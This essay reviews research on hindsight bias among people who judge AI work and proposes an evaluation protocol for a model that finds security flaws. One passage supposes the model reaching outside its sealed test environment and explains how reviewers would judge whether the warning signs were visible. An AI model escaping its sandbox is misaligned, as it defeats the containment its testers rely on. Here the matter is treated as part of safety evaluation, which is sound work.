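In the first experiment, 97 "performers" watched blurred photographs grow slowly clearer but stop before they were sharp. Half of the photographs contained people, and the performers rated how likely each one was to contain a person. Three groups of 20 evaluators then watched the same blurred photographs and estimated what share of the performers had said there was a person. Everyone could earn up to $10 extra for accuracy.

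If evaluators could ignore the answer, they would give the same estimate for two photographs that had looked equally human to the performers, even if only one really contained a person. The researchers therefore measured the gap between estimates for photographs with and without people, after allowing for what the performers had said:

| What evaluators learned before the blurred photograph | Gap in their estimates (percentage points) |
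|---|---|
| They saw the sharp photograph | 35 |
| They read whether it contained a person | 18 |
| Nothing | 8 |

The gap was about twice as large for evaluators who had seen the sharp photograph as for those who had only read that there was a person. Those who had seen the photograph knew exactly where to look, while the others still had to search. If this carries over to AI, a reviewer who has only heard that a model solved a problem will be less biased than one who has read the solution.

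The second experiment tracked the eye movements of 31 new performers and of 19 new evaluators who had seen the sharp photographs. For photographs with people, the bias was largest where the two groups looked at different places. In the quarter of these photographs with the least similar gazes, the 95% confidence interval for the median bias was about 10 to 17 points, compared with 2 to 10 points in the quarter with the most similar gazes. For photographs without people, the difference was not significant and ran in the opposite direction.

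In the third experiment, 34 evaluators judged half of the photographs as before. For the other half, moving dots showed them where performers had looked. On photographs that contained people, their average bias fell from 6.7 points to 3.2. But bias also fell, from 7.9 points to 6.3, among 37 evaluators who never saw the dots. Nearly half of the improvement might have happened without the dots, and the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.20).

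The dots did make estimates more accurate, with the typical error falling significantly more among evaluators who saw them than among those who didn't (*p* < 0.01). Wu, Shimojo and colleagues suggest that some people in the comparison group noticed the bias and lowered all their estimates, which reduces the average bias without distinguishing hard photographs from easy ones. The dots may have helped evaluators make that distinction. For photographs without people, the dots had no significant effect on either measure.

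The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's title that shared attention reduces hindsight bias. The experiment is still encouraging, because evaluators who can tell hard problems from easy ones are more useful than those who apply the same correction to everything.

For an AI-generated proof, the equivalent of the dots would be notes from specialists who tried the problem without seeing the solution. A log of the AI's own failed attempts is a poorer substitute, because it shows what was hard for the AI, but a person might have avoided those mistakes or made different ones. The notes also need to be a fair sample, because evaluators who see only the worst failures may conclude that the problem was harder than it was.

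Lunney and Johnson did something similar in their toothbrush experiment by showing some students four designs. Far fewer of these students called the real design obvious than students who saw it alone. But they also didn't know which design was real, so the alternatives may not have caused the difference. Evaluators who copy this method should vary the order of the alternatives, since the first design on the list may have had an advantage.

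### Thinking of other ways it could have gone

An evaluator can ask reviewers to think of their own alternatives instead of supplying them, but the results are mixed. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues counted 18 questions in five studies of this method. The bias fell significantly on ten and rose significantly on two.

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found one reason for the failures. They asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Listing ten felt difficult and increased the bias, probably because people reasoned that if other outcomes were so hard to think of, there couldn't have been many. Those who listed only two found it easier and showed no significant hindsight bias.

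A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, used a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing 12 alternatives again increased the bias, except among people who attributed their difficulty in listing them to their own lack of knowledge, for whom it tended to reduce the bias.

How well the method works may also depend on who uses it. Conklin reports that it had no effect on practising state judges who evaluated an auditor's decisions. In another study, mock jurors became less biased after ranking the likelihood of several outcomes. Conklin doubts that a court would let a lawyer give jurors a written exercise, but an AI evaluator could include one on a review form.

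The form should ask for two other approaches that a specialist might have tried first. If it asked for ten, the reviewer might struggle to list them and conclude that the successful approach was the only sensible one. This is most likely when the proof comes from a neighbouring field, because the reviewer knows few of its techniques. The form could therefore include a note that struggling to think of alternatives may only reflect unfamiliarity with the field.

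### Warnings

General warnings about hindsight bias usually don't reduce it. They had little or no detectable effect in experiments by Fischhoff, by Mandel, and by Kamin and Rachlinski. Conklin mentions evidence that telling people to ignore a fact can make them rely on it more.

Specific warnings may work better. Conklin describes an experiment by Clarkson and colleagues (2002) in which mock jurors judged an auditor. An instruction that defined hindsight bias had no effect. Jurors showed less bias when a longer version gave examples of what the auditor could not have known, such as a deepening recession, and said that using this information would be "inappropriate and unfair".

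Stallard and Worthington (1998), in *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments*, studied what a defence lawyer could do at the end of a trial. The Jury Expert (2013) reports that significantly fewer mock jurors found negligence when the closing argument included four elements:

- a plausible way in which events could have turned out differently
- information that became available only afterwards and that nobody could have foreseen
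- repeated appeals to concentrate on the time before the outcome
- an explicit caution against "Monday-morning quarterbacking", an American phrase for criticising Sunday's football decisions once the result is known

The lawyer used all four, so the caution may not have been the part that worked. The lawyer was also arguing for a particular verdict, so a fall in findings of negligence could mean either that the speech corrected the jurors' bias or that it simply persuaded them to side with the defendant.

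Conklin's own experiment has a related problem. Half of its 132 online participants read a warning before learning the facts, not afterwards. The warning explained that people overestimate the chance of an injury once they know it happened. All the participants then read about either a political rally that led to two killings or a prank that gave an old man a heart attack. On average, those who had read the warning put the likelihood of injury at 41.9%, while the others put it at 56.0% (*p* = 0.0069).

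Conklin calls the warning highly effective, but the experiment had no foresight group. If people who didn't know about the injuries would have answered 42%, the warning worked perfectly. If they would have answered 55%, there was almost no bias to remove, and the warning made the estimates worse. Participants who read that people's estimates are too high may have lowered theirs whether or not they were biased. To test this, researchers could repeat the experiment with two more groups who don't learn the outcome, and warn only one of them.

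AI evaluators can use warnings because they are easy to add, but should not rely on them. "Beware of hindsight" is probably too vague to help. For the unit distance conjecture, a better warning would tell reviewers that most mathematicians believed it was true before May 2026, and that a mathematician choosing what to work on didn't know a counterexample existed. After an accident in a safety test, the warning could list what the testers learned only later.

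### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

*Cognitive forcing* uses procedures that make people think before they accept a recommendation. For example, a program may hide an AI's answer until the user has entered their own. Designers use it mainly to reduce over-reliance on AI, but it might also reduce hindsight bias by letting reviewers experience some of the problem's difficulty.

The two most relevant experiments had conflicting results. In one, anagrams seemed harder to people who had tried to solve them. In the other, the real toothbrush seemed more obvious to students who had first written down an idea of their own, though this second result could be due to chance.

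How seriously a reviewer attempts the problem may matter. People who struggle with an anagram for a minute learn that it is hard, but writing "thinner bristles" on a form doesn't teach a reviewer how hard it is to design a toothbrush, and the reviewer may feel that the inventor's idea was similar to their own. Reviewers should therefore make a serious attempt and record how far they got, so that others can check whether the attempt was close to the solution.

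Making people work without AI first can also have drawbacks. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 148 three-person teams designed products. Some could use a language model for 15 minutes while looking for ideas, and others only for the next 15 minutes, when they were supposed to choose the best ones. Experts rated the early group's work 0.62 standard deviations more creative. The late group did not do detectably better than teams without AI.

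This is a reason not to delay AI help when the aim is to produce something good. It has little bearing on reviewers who only judge how hard a finished solution was to find. For them, seeing the AI's ideas early may be the problem. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which writers converged on a language model's suggestions if they consulted it before thinking for themselves, but not if they consulted it afterwards.

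Huang and colleagues also had ten leading language models judge the teams' work. The models detected the benefit of having AI but not the disadvantage of getting it late. Anyone who tests a remedy for hindsight bias should therefore be careful about using AI judges to decide whether it worked.

Some AI researchers have tried recording their own judgements first. In the 2025 study of AI errors by Oliveira and colleagues, three evaluators rated chatbots' answers, and two analysts then studied the ratings for signs of misjudgement. Once analysts know that an evaluator missed an error, they may think it was easy to spot. To avoid this hindsight bias, the two analysts rated all the answers themselves before reading the evaluators' ratings.

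Every analyst in the study took this step, so the study can't show whether it helped. The step also couldn't put the analysts in the evaluators' position, because the analysts had written the questions. In the third round, some questions were about events and documents that didn't exist, such as a summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, and the analysts knew about these traps before they read any answers. People who write a test will probably underestimate how hard its traps are to notice, even if they take the test themselves.

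### A protocol for one evaluation

Suppose a team is testing how well a new AI model finds security flaws. The team prepares 30 programs in a sealed test environment, and the model reports flaws in 20 of them. The team needs to know whether the flaws are real, how hard they were to find, whether the model's techniques were new, and how much the model would help an attacker. The following plan assigns these questions to different people. All the numbers are invented.

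| Purpose | Who does the work | What they see | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate difficulty | 12 specialists, before the model's test | The programs | 120 |
| Check the estimates | Four other specialists on each of five programs | The programs | Up to 400 |
| Measure the hindsight shift | 12 further specialists, after the test | The programs and the model's reports | 80 |
| Judge novelty | The first 12 specialists, and two people who sort their ideas | The programs, then the ideas | 100 |
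| Judge correctness | Two checkers for each flaw | Everything | 80 |
| Judge risk | 40 less experienced programmers, half of them with the model | A separate, harmless test program | 320 |

To measure difficulty, the team recruits 24 specialists and randomly divides them into two groups. Before the model's test, the first group studies the programs and estimates how many hours a specialist would need for a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw in each. After the test, the second group answers the same question, in the same words, but can see the model's reports. The question must state whether the imagined specialist may use AI tools.

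Suppose the first group's average for the 20 programs is 40 hours, and the average for the second group, which had read the reports, is 25. The hindsight shift is −15 hours. The team should use the first group's figure, but it may also be wrong, so other specialists attempt five of the programs. If they take one and a half times as long as the first group predicted for those five, the best estimate for all 20 rises to 60 hours.

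**Novelty.** When the first group estimates the difficulty, each specialist also writes down two techniques worth trying on each program. After the test, two people compare these ideas with a list of four techniques for each program, in random order, and decide which technique, if any, each idea matches. The model used one of the four, but the two people don't know which one worked, so they can't interpret a vague idea to fit it. If nine of the 12 specialists suggested the model's technique, it was not new. If none did, it probably was new, although up to about 22% of all specialists might still have suggested it (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

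The evaluators who check correctness should have as much information as possible, including the model's report, the program's code and the results of running the attack in the test environment. They do not rate difficulty or novelty.

To assess risk, the team decides before the test which results would call for stronger safeguards. It measures uplift by comparing programmers who have the model with programmers who don't. It also records how likely it thinks the model is to reach outside the test environment, and why. If the model does so, reviewers should first read the records, with the endings removed, of several tests, including some that ended without trouble. If they can't pick out the test that went wrong, its warning signs were probably not as clear as they now seem.

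The whole plan takes up to 1,100 hours of work, or $165,000 at $150 an hour. The team could save 80 hours by leaving out the second group of specialists, whose answers measure the bias but don't improve the estimate of difficulty.

Small groups are the plan's main weakness. The team would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.39 standard deviations, the average in the older literature. On any one program, with 12 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a shift about three times that size. Averaging over 20 programs helps, but it can't remove the effect of a few specialists who always guess high. The test of uplift, with 20 programmers in each group, could also reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in the success rate from 10% to 50%.

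The second group's lower estimates might also be partly justified, since the model's success is evidence that the flaws were easier to find than they looked. A third group, which learned that the model had succeeded but didn't see its reports, would help separate the effect of knowing this from the effect of reading the solution. The team can run timed attempts only on programs that people might finish in about 20 hours, so the correction may be wrong for the hardest programs, which matter most for safety.

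A team that can't afford the full plan should at least pay for the 120 hours of estimates before the test. It can check the flaws again next year, but once the model's reports have circulated, it may not find 12 specialists who haven't read them.
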